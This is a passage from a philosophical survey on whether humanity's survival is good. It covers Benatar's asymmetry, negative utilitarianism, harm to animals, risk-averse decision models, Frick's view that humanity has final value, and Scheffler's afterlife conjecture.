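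One reply is that Benatar uses two standards to judge the case where a person never exists. If "good" means good for the person, absent pain is merely not bad, like absent pleasure, because there is no person to benefit. If "good" means that the world is better, absent pain may be good, but a world without the pleasure also seems worse. On either reading, absent pain and absent pleasure are treated alike, and never existing loses its claimed advantage. Benatar can defend the asymmetry by pointing to what it explains, but there are other explanations. For example, people may have a stronger duty to avoid causing misery than to create happiness.

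Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, disputes the inference drawn from the table, not the table itself. He imagines a man, Csaba, who might live for two periods or not at all.

| Outcome | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | – | – |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Great pleasure, then some pain | 5 | −1 |

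Benatar says that a life without any pain would be neither a harm nor a benefit, so the second outcome, in which Csaba feels no pain, is no worse for him than never existing. The third outcome includes pain, but it seems better for him than the second because the extra pleasure more than makes up for the pain. If so, the third outcome cannot be worse for him than never existing either. To avoid this result, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it can ever be better to undergo pain at one time for greater happiness at another.

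This objection seems to me stronger than the first, because it holds even if all four cells are right. But it does not show that most lives are worth starting. Benatar also argues, without relying on the asymmetry, that human life is much worse than people think and that biases distort their reports of how well they are doing.

### Giving priority to suffering

Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. Negative utilitarianism, as a theory of value, likewise holds that an outcome is worse if it contains more suffering, however much happiness it also contains. On this view, no world can be better than an empty one, and any world with suffering is worse. A less extreme view holds only that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness for other people makes up for it. But a long human future would almost certainly contain such suffering.

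In 1958, R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian would have to approve of using a weapon that killed every human instantly and painlessly, because everyone who goes on living will suffer to some extent. Mogensen points out that animals would still suffer after the last human had died, so negative utilitarianism clearly favours human extinction only if everything else that can suffer dies out too.

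Knutsson (2019) accepts that negative utilitarianism could imply that killing everyone is right, but replies that traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness, is no better off. Traditional utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a paradise without suffering if they were replaced with beings who would have slightly more well-being in total. Negative utilitarianism would not require this, since there is no suffering to prevent. Knutsson adds that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. Killing people to make room for happier ones cannot be justified in this way.

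Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, concedes that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, but he offers new objections that he thinks do not. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that the new objections also have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, and that these are worse. Another defence, Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), revises the theory by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, in order to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

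Knutsson's comparison is effective against traditional utilitarians, but it does not answer people who find both theories monstrous. Those people object mainly to the killing, however, and someone can think an empty world would be best and also think that nobody may kill to bring it about. Smart's example of the weapon therefore does little to show that an empty world would be worse, and it does not apply to the contented last generation, whose members die of old age.

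Under strict negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, so survival has no final value. Knutsson goes further and denies that anything has positive final value for individuals. According to Torres, he also says that an empty world would be the best possible world but not a good one. Someone who merely gives suffering priority over other values can agree that survival has final value, but will think severe suffering always outweighs it.

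A more popular view can seem to lead to the same conclusion. On this view, known as the asymmetry about procreation, adding miserable lives makes the world worse, while adding happy lives is neutral. Nils Holtug objected that a few of the billions of future people will be miserable, and the happy lives would do nothing to offset this. Mogensen replies that the objection assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad. As we have already seen, neutrality can be greedy, meaning that something neutral can cancel out something bad. Take a world with one person at welfare 5. On the neutral view, adding two people at 1 does not make it worse. Adding one at −1 and one at 5 seems better than adding two at 1, so that cannot make the world worse either, even though it adds a miserable life.

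But added lives can also cancel out good things. Suppose humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake and also brings billions of new people into existence. Their lives, though neutral, may cancel out that value, so that survival is no better on the whole than extinction. Indifference to survival usually contradicts the view that survival has final value, but in this case it doesn't.

### Harm to animals

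Les Knight, an American environmentalist, launched the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in 1991. He asks people to stop having children so that the biosphere can recover. The movement rejects coercion and mass suicide, and its slogan is "May we live long and die out". Knight thinks Shakespeare's plays and Einstein's work are worth less than a tiger. He would want humanity to die out even if people learned to live sustainably, because they might go back to their old ways.

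In 2018, the philosopher Todd May based a different argument on the torment that people inflict on animals. He expected it to continue and probably increase, and argued that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. His argument depends on that forecast and would lose much of its force if people gave up factory farming.

It also depends on how bad the animals' lives are. Knutsson quotes estimates by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, on a scale from −10 to 10.

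| US farm animals, worst-off first by Shields's estimate | Shields | Norwood |
|---|---|---|
| Broilers (meat chickens) | −8 | 3 |
| Caged laying hens | −7 | −8 |
| Pigs | −5 | −2 |
| Dairy cattle | 0 | 4 |
| Beef cattle | 2 | 6 |

They disagree most about chickens raised for meat. The United States produced nearly nine billion of them in 2007. Norwood and his co-author Jayson Lusk emphasise that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only 5% die before slaughter. Hal Herzog describes birds that never see the sky and develop blisters and sores from lying in dirty litter. Knutsson thinks Norwood's scores are too optimistic.

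People have also greatly reduced the number of wild animals. Mogensen cites average declines of 28% among land vertebrates and 22% among marine vertebrates over about forty years. If wild animals have good lives, this is a further harm. But many species produce enormous numbers of young, nearly all of which soon die, and some writers conclude that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. If they are right, the decline counts in humanity's favour, though Mogensen considers the evidence for their view far from conclusive.

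Whether it is bad for humans to displace wild animals also depends on population ethics. Suppose that wild animals' lives are barely worth living. On the total view, enough of them would be better than a flourishing human civilisation that displaces them, which is the repugnant conclusion with animals in place of people. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed level from each life's welfare. If that level is 10, an animal with welfare 2 counts as −8, so destroying wildlife improves the world. Setting the level at zero for ants and higher for humans would avoid this result for ants, but it would also imply that enough ants are better than any human civilisation.

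Mogensen also considers measuring each life by two numbers, one for higher goods such as understanding and artistic creation and one for lower pleasures and pains. The first number always takes precedence, and the second only breaks ties. A human population with higher goods is then better than any number of barely good animal lives, and no number of mildly bad animal lives can outweigh it. This defends survival against May's argument, but it has the troubling implication that one person's higher goods can outweigh the pain of any number of chickens.

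Human extinction would not necessarily help animals. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related species. Farming would end, but wild animals would live much as they did before. In roughly a billion years, the brightening sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for them unless our descendants intervene. Intervening would benefit the animals only if their lives are good.

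Humanity could be valuable for its own sake even if all these arguments are right. The philosopher Robert Nozick came closer to denying that value when he wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be "a special tragedy", because the species had lost its worthy status. Mogensen uses the remark to question whether we should preserve humanity as we would a great painting. He adds that people who want to preserve valuable things should also want to preserve the species that humans are driving to extinction.

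### Artificial minds, equality and excellence

The way people treat animals may be a bad sign for how they would treat artificial minds, if there are any, since people may see such minds mainly as tools. Artificial minds could be easy to copy, which could make their effect on the total value of the future enormous, for good or ill. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy of emulated human minds in which copies that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. If their lives are just worth living, creating vast numbers of them may be good on the total view, while the whole economy may be a catastrophe on a critical-level view. Mogensen concentrates on animals because it is so hard to reason about minds very unlike any we know.

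Mogensen also examines an argument from equality. If it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own, more births will mean more of this bad thing. Whether they make matters worse overall depends on how we measure inequality. In a population of two people with welfare 10 and 20, the gaps between every pair add up to 10. In a population with one person at 10 and 999 at 20, they add up to 9,990. The Gini coefficient, which averages the gaps, is about 0.17 for the first and 0.0005 for the second, so by that measure the larger population is more equal. Another reply is to count pairs of equals as good, since the larger population has 498,501 of them. He finds it credible that adding up the gaps is the right measure. If it is, equality counts against survival, though other values may outweigh it.

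Thomas Hurka has argued that we should judge excellence by averaging achievements instead of adding them up. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career as a film-maker might have been greater if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. Similarly, a shorter human history might be better if the later centuries would be comfortable but mediocre. Excellence would still have final value on this view, but prolonging humanity would not always serve it.

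### Survival as a gamble

Even if survival is likely to be good, it might turn out horribly. Richard Pettigrew built a model in which one unit of value is a year of very good human life.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |
| Extinction this century | 1 in 100 | 10^4 |
| Mediocre | about 99 in 100 | 10^11 |
| Long and very happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |

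The expected value of human survival is about 10^14, far above the value of extinction. But some decision theorists, notably Lara Buchak, think it can be rational to give bad outcomes a weight greater than their probability. One way is to start with the value of the worst outcome and add each successive improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. The happy future then gets a weight of 1 in 10 billion, and the weight of the miserable one roughly doubles. This lowers the value of survival to about −2 × 10^12, which is below the value of extinction.

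Mogensen replies that extinction is also a gamble. Animals would remain, and an artificial intelligence that had caused the extinction might shape the future in ways that are harder to predict than anything humans would do. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can also make a cautious person more willing to gamble. A person who squares probabilities in this way prefers a sure gain of 2 to an even chance of gaining 1 or 4, which scores only 1.75. But if she does not know whether she starts from 0, 5 or 10, and gives these probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the sure gain scores 5.4 and the gamble 5.57, so she should gamble. When Mogensen adds a crude estimate of how much happiness or suffering there may be elsewhere in the universe to Pettigrew's model, survival scores higher than extinction even for people who are far more cautious.

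Uncertainty about ethics tends to lower the value of survival, because serious theories set the critical level at zero or above, and Mogensen knows of none on which inequality is good. For example, someone who is 60% confident in the total view, which sets the level at zero, and 40% confident in a critical level of 10 should act roughly as if the level were 4, if she averages the theories. Mogensen allows that some confidence in average utilitarianism might partly offset this.

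Mogensen denies that either Benatar's table or the asymmetry about procreation implies that extinction is desirable. He also thinks that philosophers have overstated the case for preserving humanity as something valuable in itself. He leaves the empirical questions aside and does not conclude that survival is good or bad.

### Good only on conditions

Many people will conclude that survival is good only if the future is good enough. *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (2015) argues that extinction is not necessarily bad, and that even imminent extinction may be preferable to some very long futures. "Good enough" is hard to define. Owen Clifton, whose paper Queen's University summarises, observes that a large enough dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia, yet losing the dystopia does not seem to matter terribly.

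Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that views on which humanity has value of its own cannot plausibly resolve conflicts between that value and the welfare of future people. He concludes that we should explain the badness of extinction by welfare alone. But this would treat the two values as contradictory when one may only outweigh the other. Values such as honesty and kindness also conflict, sometimes with no clear resolution, and people do not usually infer that one of them is not a value.

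### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will end some day whatever anyone does. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that when this happens does not matter from an impersonal standpoint. As Cholbi reports his view, extinction can seem bad only from a "generation-centered perspective", that of people in a particular generation. Lenman's view contradicts the claim that humanity's continuation has impersonal final value.

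The fact that humanity must end does not by itself show that its survival is bad or indifferent. Every person must die too, but it is usually worse to die at thirty than at eighty. Even if something else would soon have wiped humanity out, that would not show it either. Mogensen borrows an example from Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman absent-mindedly steps in front of a bus and is killed. If we compared her death with surviving the same crash and dying of her injuries a few weeks later, it would hardly seem tragic. We should instead compare it with the life she would have had if the crash had never happened. Likewise, we should compare extinction in a war with a future without that war, not with one in which the war took a year longer to kill everyone.

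However, the comparison with an individual also fails because the woman loses decades she would have lived, whereas generations that never exist lose nothing and earlier ones have already had their lives. The comparison holds only if unlived good lives are a loss or humanity itself is something whose history can be cut short. Lenman's conclusion therefore requires neutrality about whether further generations exist, as well as certainty that humanity will end.

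His claim is more plausible if it concerns only the date at which humanity ends. If the same generations could live the same lives a thousand years later, it is hard to see why that would be better. But a later end ordinarily means more generations, and the dispute is about whether those add value.

Lenman thinks the wish for humanity to go on can be a central and virtuous part of an ethical life. People want successors who will remember them and care about their work, much as they want children. This wish is a matter of partiality, and it is outweighed if the successors would suffer badly. The last generation in the opening case freely chose to have no children. If its members had no wish for successors, Lenman's account seems to give them nothing to regret.

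## Humanity as something valuable for its own sake

The argument of Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) gives the last generation something to regret, whatever its members wish for. Frick holds that humanity itself has final value and that people therefore have reason to keep it going. In outline:

1. Humanity has final value, as species, cultures, wonders of nature and great works of art may have.
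2. The fitting response to the final value of something that can last, given care, includes a disposition to ensure that it survives.
3. Humanity can last, but only if there are later generations.
4. So people have reason to ensure that there are later generations, and this reason does not depend on the value of adding happy lives.

Frick needs such an argument because he accepts much of the intuition of neutrality. He thinks a person's well-being has value on the condition that the person exists. If there will be two people, it is better that they have welfare 5 and 5 than 5 and 3, even if the second person would be different in each case. But this gives nobody a reason to bring a second person into existence. Broome objects that such neutrality is greedy, but Frick thinks the most plausible version of it can be greedy.

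Greedy neutrality creates a difficulty for Frick's own conclusion, because the added lives may cancel out humanity's final value. He could answer that his conclusion concerns reasons to protect a valuable thing, and that such reasons do not depend on how whole worlds rank. A curator has reason to protect a Vermeer even if she cannot say whether its survival makes the world better overall.

Frick takes no stand on how strong the reason is, or on exactly what it is a reason to do, so his argument supports only the modest claim that survival is one value among several. Officials choosing between hospitals and asteroid-spotting telescopes would have a reason to buy telescopes that doesn't depend on the number of future lives, but they would not know how much to spend. The argument does explain why someone might prefer ten centuries with 10 billion people in each to a single century with 100 billion,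 since anyone who values humanity in Frick's way has reason to want it to last.

### Species, capacities or history

According to Frick, humanity is special because of its capacities for complex language, rational thought and responding to moral reasons, its ability to produce and appreciate art and science, and its sense of history. This leaves open whether to preserve the species, those capacities wherever they occur, or one particular history. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns shows that philosophers use the word in several of these senses and offers cases that distinguish them.

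In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched. She also imagines that machines, either uploaded human minds or conscious artificial intelligences, carry on science and art after the last human is gone. Frick imagines a case where each generation starts from scratch without knowing that any earlier one existed. He thinks the species would survive in that case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would not.

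| Case | The species | The capacities | A shared history |
|---|---|---|---|
| One couple survives and cannot rebuild | Yes | In part | Yes |
| A virus takes away everyone's reason | Yes | No | No |
| Every life is wretched | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each generation starts from scratch | Yes | In part | No |
| Machines carry on science and art | No | Yes | Arguably |

*Whether humanity survives, depending on what the word means.*

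If only the species mattered, the virus would destroy nothing that Frick argues is valuable, which few people would accept. If only the capacities mattered, the machines would be as valuable as we are. Some philosophers welcome this result. Finneron-Burns notes that Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord would extend the word to any new moral agents that humans bring about.

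But these capacities may give us no reason to prolong humanity's survival. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton examines the view that we should postpone extinction so that rational activity continues. He objects that "we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people". This is Narveson's slogan with rationality in place of happiness. Anyone who finds Narveson's slogan convincing will probably find Clifton's hard to resist, since a person who is never conceived no more misses out on rational activity than on happiness.

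Frick can avoid this objection by saying that the capacities make humanity valuable but that humanity itself is the thing to preserve. A cathedral may be valuable because of its proportions, but someone who loves it wants that particular building to stand, and other well-proportioned buildings would not make up for its loss. This also helps answer Tucker's objection to the example of Lincoln's pen, that value derived from another good is not final. The cathedral's proportions explain why it is good without being a separate good from which its value derives.

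Anyone who accepts this answer must also accept that history is important, because only its past distinguishes the cathedral from a perfect copy. Rational beings on another planet would be valuable too, but their survival would not make up for the end of humanity. This makes Frick's view similar to the conservatism of G. A. Cohen, who thought we should keep valuable things even when we could replace them with slightly better ones. Machines that had learned everything from us are a harder case than aliens, because they might be continuing the same history.

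Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity ends in all three of her named cases and also when machines take over, however well they do. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that bodies matter because we feel kinship with our own kind. But kinship is a reason to favour our own kind, whereas Frick's first premise is about a value that someone outside our species could also recognise. Because her definition includes flourishing, it also implies that if every life were wretched for a century and then conditions improved, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. It is more natural to say that humanity survived throughout.

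### Paintings, forests and concerts

The comparison with other species supports Frick's first premise less than it seems to. If every species has final value simply as a species, humanity has no more of it than a species of beetle, and the malaria parasite has it too. Frick cites Holmes Rolston's defence of the intrinsic value of species, but the capacities Frick himself lists are those that set humans apart. If those capacities explain humanity's value, the comparison with other species doesn't support the premise, which then has to rest on the comparison with artworks and cultures, and that will not persuade a hedonist.

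Artworks also differ from humanity in how they last. Frick says that we can cherish, protect or respect something without wanting more instances of it, and he uses this to distinguish humanity's survival from an increase in its numbers. Finneron-Burns objects that humans die, while the Great Sphinx of Giza lasts as long as people look after it. She argues that if Frick means we can respect the value of humans without creating more of them, then we can respect it and let humanity die out. He has told her that he does not intend this conclusion. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which will disappear unless new trees replace the dead ones.

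The forest is a good comparison for Frick. People who value a forest have reason to replace its trees, but they need not want it to spread over the next valley. Someone who values humanity likewise has reason to want enough new people in each generation to keep it going, but no reason of this kind to want more people alive at the same time. Finneron-Burns asks how many people it takes to make up humanity. There is no exact answer, just as there is no exact number of trees that makes a forest, though two are clearly too few and a million are enough.

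Unlike trees, people have their own lives to plan. Keeping humanity going requires some of them to have children, and a government that forced them to would wrong them even if humanity is as valuable as Frick thinks. Since he does not specify which actions his reasons support, he can say that they favour making parenthood easier without favouring compulsion. But if everyone still declines to have children, regret may be the only further response his argument permits.

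Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that we can value a concert or a passing sensation without being concerned for its survival. Frick therefore claims only that this concern is part of valuing things that can survive for long periods with adequate care, such as persons, objects, species and languages. Humanity is one of these things. He suggests that we cherish them but savour concerts and sensations. Yet cherishing a person doesn't always mean prolonging her life. If she is old and refuses further treatment, respecting her may mean letting her die. A last generation that unanimously chooses to have no children is more like this patient than like a museum that neglects a Vermeer. The comparison is imperfect, because the patient decides only for herself, while the last generation also ends something that its ancestors made.

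### When the lives are bad

Frick hopes humanity will flourish, and does not want it to survive in all circumstances. He says that if future lives were not worth living, the reason to ensure survival "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled". If the reason is outweighed, humanity is still valuable for its own sake in a miserable future but the misery counts for more, whereas if it is cancelled, humanity does not have that value in such a future.

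Fanciullo argues that Frick faces trouble either way. Suppose there will be 1,000 future people, each with a life either barely worth living (+1) or barely not worth living (−1), and that extinction scores 0. If all the lives are bad, Fanciullo thinks extinction is better, and he expects Frick to agree. If all are good, survival is better. If the good lives are then changed to bad ones, one at a time, survival at some point stops being better than extinction. Where that happens depends on how much value humanity adds.

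| Value humanity adds | Good lives at the break-even point | Bad lives at the break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 499 | 501 |
| 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 800 | 100 | 900 |

If a future with 499 good lives and 501 bad ones is no better than extinction, humanity adds a value of at most 2, the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. That is very little for something Frick compares with great works of art. If that future is still better than extinction, Frick has to say where survival stops being better, and Fanciullo sees no principled reason to set humanity's value at, say, 200 rather than 800.

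Frick might reply that some of these futures are incommensurate with extinction, like the options facing Sartre's student. But if a future with only bad lives is definitely worse than extinction, there must be some point at which futures stop being incommensurate with extinction and become worse than it. Fanciullo thinks any choice of that point would be just as arbitrary.

The charge of arbitrariness applies to almost any pair of values that can conflict, such as honesty and kindness. Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown such views to be false, since there may be a correct answer that we cannot find. He thinks the apparent arbitrariness should still make us suspicious, because his preferred view counts only the total goodness of future lives and always gives a straightforward answer. But the answer is straightforward only because every life in the example already has a score. To assign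 those scores, someone must first decide how much joy makes up for how much pain. His preferred view is also the total view, which leads to the repugnant conclusion.

The charge that humanity's value would be tiny doesn't hold if that value depends on total welfare. Suppose humanity adds a million as long as total welfare is not negative, and nothing otherwise. Survival then stops being better than extinction at 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, as those who make the charge assume it must. But with 600 good lives and 400 bad ones, extinction would mean a loss of 1,000,200, compared with only 200 on the total view. Extinction is worse than survival in nearly all the same cases on both views, but by very different amounts, which matters when deciding how much to spend on preventing it, for example on telescopes that detect asteroids.

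Fanciullo has since narrowed his attack. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) separates "outright" value views from "conditional" ones, on which humanity has its additional value only if some condition holds, and concludes that many conditional views avoid the earlier objections entirely. They still have drawbacks. In the example, a single life going from barely good to barely bad eliminates a million units of value. Frick could avoid this sudden drop by letting humanity's value decline gradually as lives get worse, but he would then have to say how fast it declines, which brings back the problem of arbitrariness in a milder form.

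### What people could justify to one another

Finneron-Burns also examines extinction under contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and traumatise them. She argues that only the last two count under contractualism, because an objection has to come from an individual and concern what happens to that individual. People who never exist cannot object, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on anyone in particular.

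On this account, the contented last generation does nothing wrong. If some of its members despaired that humanity was about to end, they would have an objection, but the strength of that objection would depend on their distress, not on whether humanity was worth preserving. Someone who shares Frick's view would reply that this overlooks the value of humanity itself, just as it would overlook the value of a forest to say that burning down the last one is wrong only because it upsets people.

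The two accounts can still both be right. T. M. Scanlon, whose version of contractualism is the best known, meant it to cover only what people owe to one another and accepted that other values also give us reasons. The last generation might wrong nobody and still fail to respond properly to something valuable. McCloskey's remark about the last person and the painting allows for this, because a duty concerning humanity need not be a duty to anyone.

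### Whether extinction can harm humanity

If extinction were bad for humanity itself, a person-affecting view might be able to count the opening case as a loss, because humanity would be the victim. Handfield, in *A good exit*, proposes that an event is bad for a person or a species only if things would have gone better for them in some reasonably similar course of events without it. Since humanity will end some day, extinction in 2300 can be bad for it only if a longer history would have been better for it.

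It is hard to see how a longer history could be better for humanity, as opposed to better for people, since humanity doesn't enjoy anything. A healthy birth rate is good for humanity in the sense that rain is good for a forest, because it helps it to continue. But new recruits are good for a criminal gang in the same sense, and nobody thinks that the gang has moral status or that its break-up would have a victim beyond its members. Handfield himself thinks extinction is bad mainly for the people in the last generations, not for every member of the species or because it makes the world impersonally worse.

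Measures that prolong humanity can also be bad for people. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change. If it threatens humanity's existence, drastic cuts in consumption might lengthen humanity's future but make the people now alive worse off. If the cuts caused real suffering, she is not sure that humanity's value would outweigh it.

Frick's argument doesn't require extinction to be bad for humanity itself. We can have a reason to save a Vermeer from burning without believing that the fire would be bad for the painting, which has no interests.

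### Ten thousand people or ten billion

Two possible futures each last a million years, and everyone in them flourishes at a welfare level of 80 and lives for eighty years. The population is always 10,000 in the first and 10 billion in the second. The first contains 125 million lives and the second 125 trillion, so the second is a million times as good on the total view. On the average view they are equally good. Frick's argument gives no direct reason to prefer the larger population, because humanity survives in both futures, and ten thousand people can talk, reason, make music and know their own history.

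Frick leaves open when a larger population is better than a smaller one, so he need not say that the two futures are equally good. He also allows that a perfectionist might think the lives of van Gogh and Kafka improved the world because of their art. If one person in ten million has such a gift, the large population has a thousand of them in every generation, while the small one has about a dozen in a million years. This reason to want more people comes from the value of great art, and someone could accept it without thinking that humanity has any value of its own.

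A larger population can also make humanity safer. Suppose the chance of extinction per century is one in ten for the small population, which a single epidemic might wipe out, and one in a thousand for the large one. If the risks stay constant, the small population will last about ten centuries on average and the large one about a thousand. Ten thousand people might also be too few to staff laboratories and universities, so some of the capacities Frick values could decline. He therefore has good reason to want many more than ten thousand people, and perhaps settlements on more than one planet. But the additional people are valuable here as a means, so this reason for growth no longer applies once a larger population would not make humanity safer or more capable.

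In the hardest version, the small population would last two million years and the large one only one million. Someone who cared only about how long humanity lasts would choose the small population, with 250 million lives in all, over the large one, with 125 trillion equally good lives. Frick can count other values too, but if added lives are mostly neutral, the trillions of lives forgone give him little reason to give up the extra million years. He could reply that a lasting thing's value does not grow in proportion to its age, since a painting that survives for two thousand years is not twice as valuable as one that survives for a thousand. That reply makes the choice less stark, but it also suggests that each further century of human history may add less value than the one before, so the reason to prolong humanity could weaken over time.

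## How the values of the living depend on later generations

The opening case assumes that a last generation could live out full and happy lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler doubts this in his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which he revised for his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He argues that much of what people care about would matter less to them if they knew that nobody would come after them. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death, not the religious kind, which he does not believe in.

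If he is right, the end of humanity would involve a loss to people who already exist. Even a person-affecting view could count that loss, because the last generation's own lives would be worse.

### Two scenarios

Scheffler first asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would say this doesn't matter because they won't be there to see it, so people evidently care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few would weigh the end of all joy and friendship against the end of all torture and injustice before deciding how to feel. He takes this as a sign that people do not care only about the best overall consequences, though he allows that they may just be jumping to a conclusion about the consequences.

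The asteroid also kills everyone's children and friends, which would horrify people even if the rest of humanity survived. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years but nobody has to die early. James imagines such general apathy that the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex, and her main character rarely gets pleasure from books, music or wine. Without relying on all these details, Scheffler proposes an "afterlife conjecture" that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

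Jonathan Schell had made a similar argument in *The Fate of the Earth*, his book about nuclear war. He distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from "the cancellation of all future generations of human beings", which he thought was in a sense the greater loss. In an extract from *On Natural Capital* (2026) on Literary Hub, the economist Partha Dasgupta reads Schell as saying that our own lives would lose value without successors. Schell's example is the artist, who could no longer count on their work having a future. Dasgupta extends the point to parents, who hand down family stories and rituals. He also points out that artists who don't have children rely on other people to have the children who will be their audience.

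### What would lose its point

| Activity | Would it matter less? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research, earthquake safety | Yes | Success may be far off, and most of those who would benefit will never exist |
| Keeping up a tradition or a nation | Yes | The aim is to hand it on |
| Novels, music, scholarship | Perhaps | They may depend on an imagined future audience |
| Food, sex, enjoying nature | Perhaps | Their place in a good life may depend on life going on |
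| Friendship | Probably not | Friends would be a comfort, though their shared interests might fade |
| Relief from severe pain | No | The pain is just as bad |
| Winning a board game | No | It never mattered outside the game |

*What Scheffler expects in a world without later generations.*

The example of cancer research may seem trivial, since it is irrational to pursue a goal one knows to be unachievable. Scheffler replies that it is surprising how willingly people work towards goals that will be reached only after they die. A researcher who expects a cure in a hundred years is not put off by knowing she will be dead by then, but she would be put off if everyone else were going to be dead too.

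His suggestion about pleasures is more speculative. People may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations. If so, we can't assume that reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding for the last people as it is for us. He concedes that individuals might react very differently.

### Would the last generation despair?

James's characters once expected humanity to continue, whereas we have always known that we will die, but Scheffler doubts that this difference fully explains their despair. He thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would be no better off, because they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He also doubts that self-interest explains the despair. The youngest would have nobody to look after them in old age, but he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity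 calmly if robots could do this, much as machines do in the opening case.

Both replies rest on his sense of what is plausible, and the novel adds little support. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that James's characters hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them, and that in the 2006 film the fighting continues even after a baby is born. The characters also did not choose to be infertile, so some of their misery is presumably that of people who want children and cannot have them. The contented last generation would not feel that misery.

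Susan Wolf, in a comment printed with the lectures, argued that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present lives, and that this would motivate them to live well. Scheffler observes that most people who don't believe in a heaven "carry on quite nicely", though many have thought life would be pointless without one. He uses this to show that people depend more on humanity's survival than on their own. Their experience is also a precedent for Wolf's optimism, since it shows that people can be wrong about what they could not live without.

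Harry Frankfurt, another commentator, considered the conjecture an empirical matter, and Hiller agrees. Hiller cites research on "generativity", a concern for later generations that the psychologist Erik Erikson thought people develop as they age. He also cites evidence from economists that people heavily discount the welfare of future generations. These findings suggest different conclusions, and both concern how much people care about posterity while they still expect it to exist. Participants in the surveys about sterilisation judged how bad extinction would be, not whether their own work would still seem worth doing. To test the conjecture directly, researchers would have to ask people about that for each activity, and people would still be guessing how they would react.

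### From losing heart to losing value

Even if the conjecture is true, the last generation might be making a mistake. Scheffler distinguishes three things that may depend on later generations: people's attitudes to their activities, the value of those activities, and whether people are justified in caring about them. The conjecture directly supports only the first kind of dependence, but he thinks it also suggests that people tacitly believe in the other two. If a drug gave the last generation the false belief that humanity would continue, they would go back to work cheerfully. But if they were offered the drug beforehand, they would not think it as good as having real successors.

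People's tacit beliefs may be false. Scheffler finds it implausible that cancer research would keep its value, but he can see both sides when a historian gives up a study of Bulgarian military history. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) asks how people ought to react. If enough other meaningful projects remained, they could make up for the lost value, so nobody's life would have to be worse overall. It could still be appropriate to lament the lack of successors.

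Scheffler's argument here assumes that valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, so people who stop valuing their work no longer think it is as worthwhile. Frankfurt denied that valuing requires this belief. If he is right, the last generation might lose interest in their work as people lose their appetite, which would not show that the work had become less worthwhile.

Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, had already argued that efforts can keep their value if humanity ends. Extinction makes only some goals unachievable. A novelist who wants readers in the year 5000 will fail, but people can still marry, travel and finish their books. Trisel thinks people who imagine looking back from the distant future and find everything futile have raised their standards without noticing. Tolstoy, for example, at first judged his efforts by whether he was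 making progress and later by whether his deeds would be forgotten. Nobody can meet the later standard, so failing to meet it does not show that his novels were worthless.

In Trisel's main example, a girl has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain, but her father decides there is no point in helping her because he has learned that humanity will perish in two weeks. His standard is plainly absurd, but Scheffler could agree that it is, because he thinks relief from severe pain would still matter. Trisel allows that researchers might consider their work on a vaccine wasted if nobody could ever complete it. The two philosophers disagree mainly about cases in between, such as a painter's work. Trisel's advice to stop treating permanence as a measure of success will help a painter who wants to be remembered forever, but not one who wants to contribute to a tradition, because that requires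 other painters to come later, even if they don't go on forever.

### If humanity must end anyway

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Suppose our activities would lose value if humanity ended soon after our deaths. It is then not obvious why they don't lose it if humanity ends in a billion years. Scheffler observes that people are not generally troubled by the distant end, but he isn't sure they have a reason for this. He suspects they simply don't know how to think about such lengths of time.

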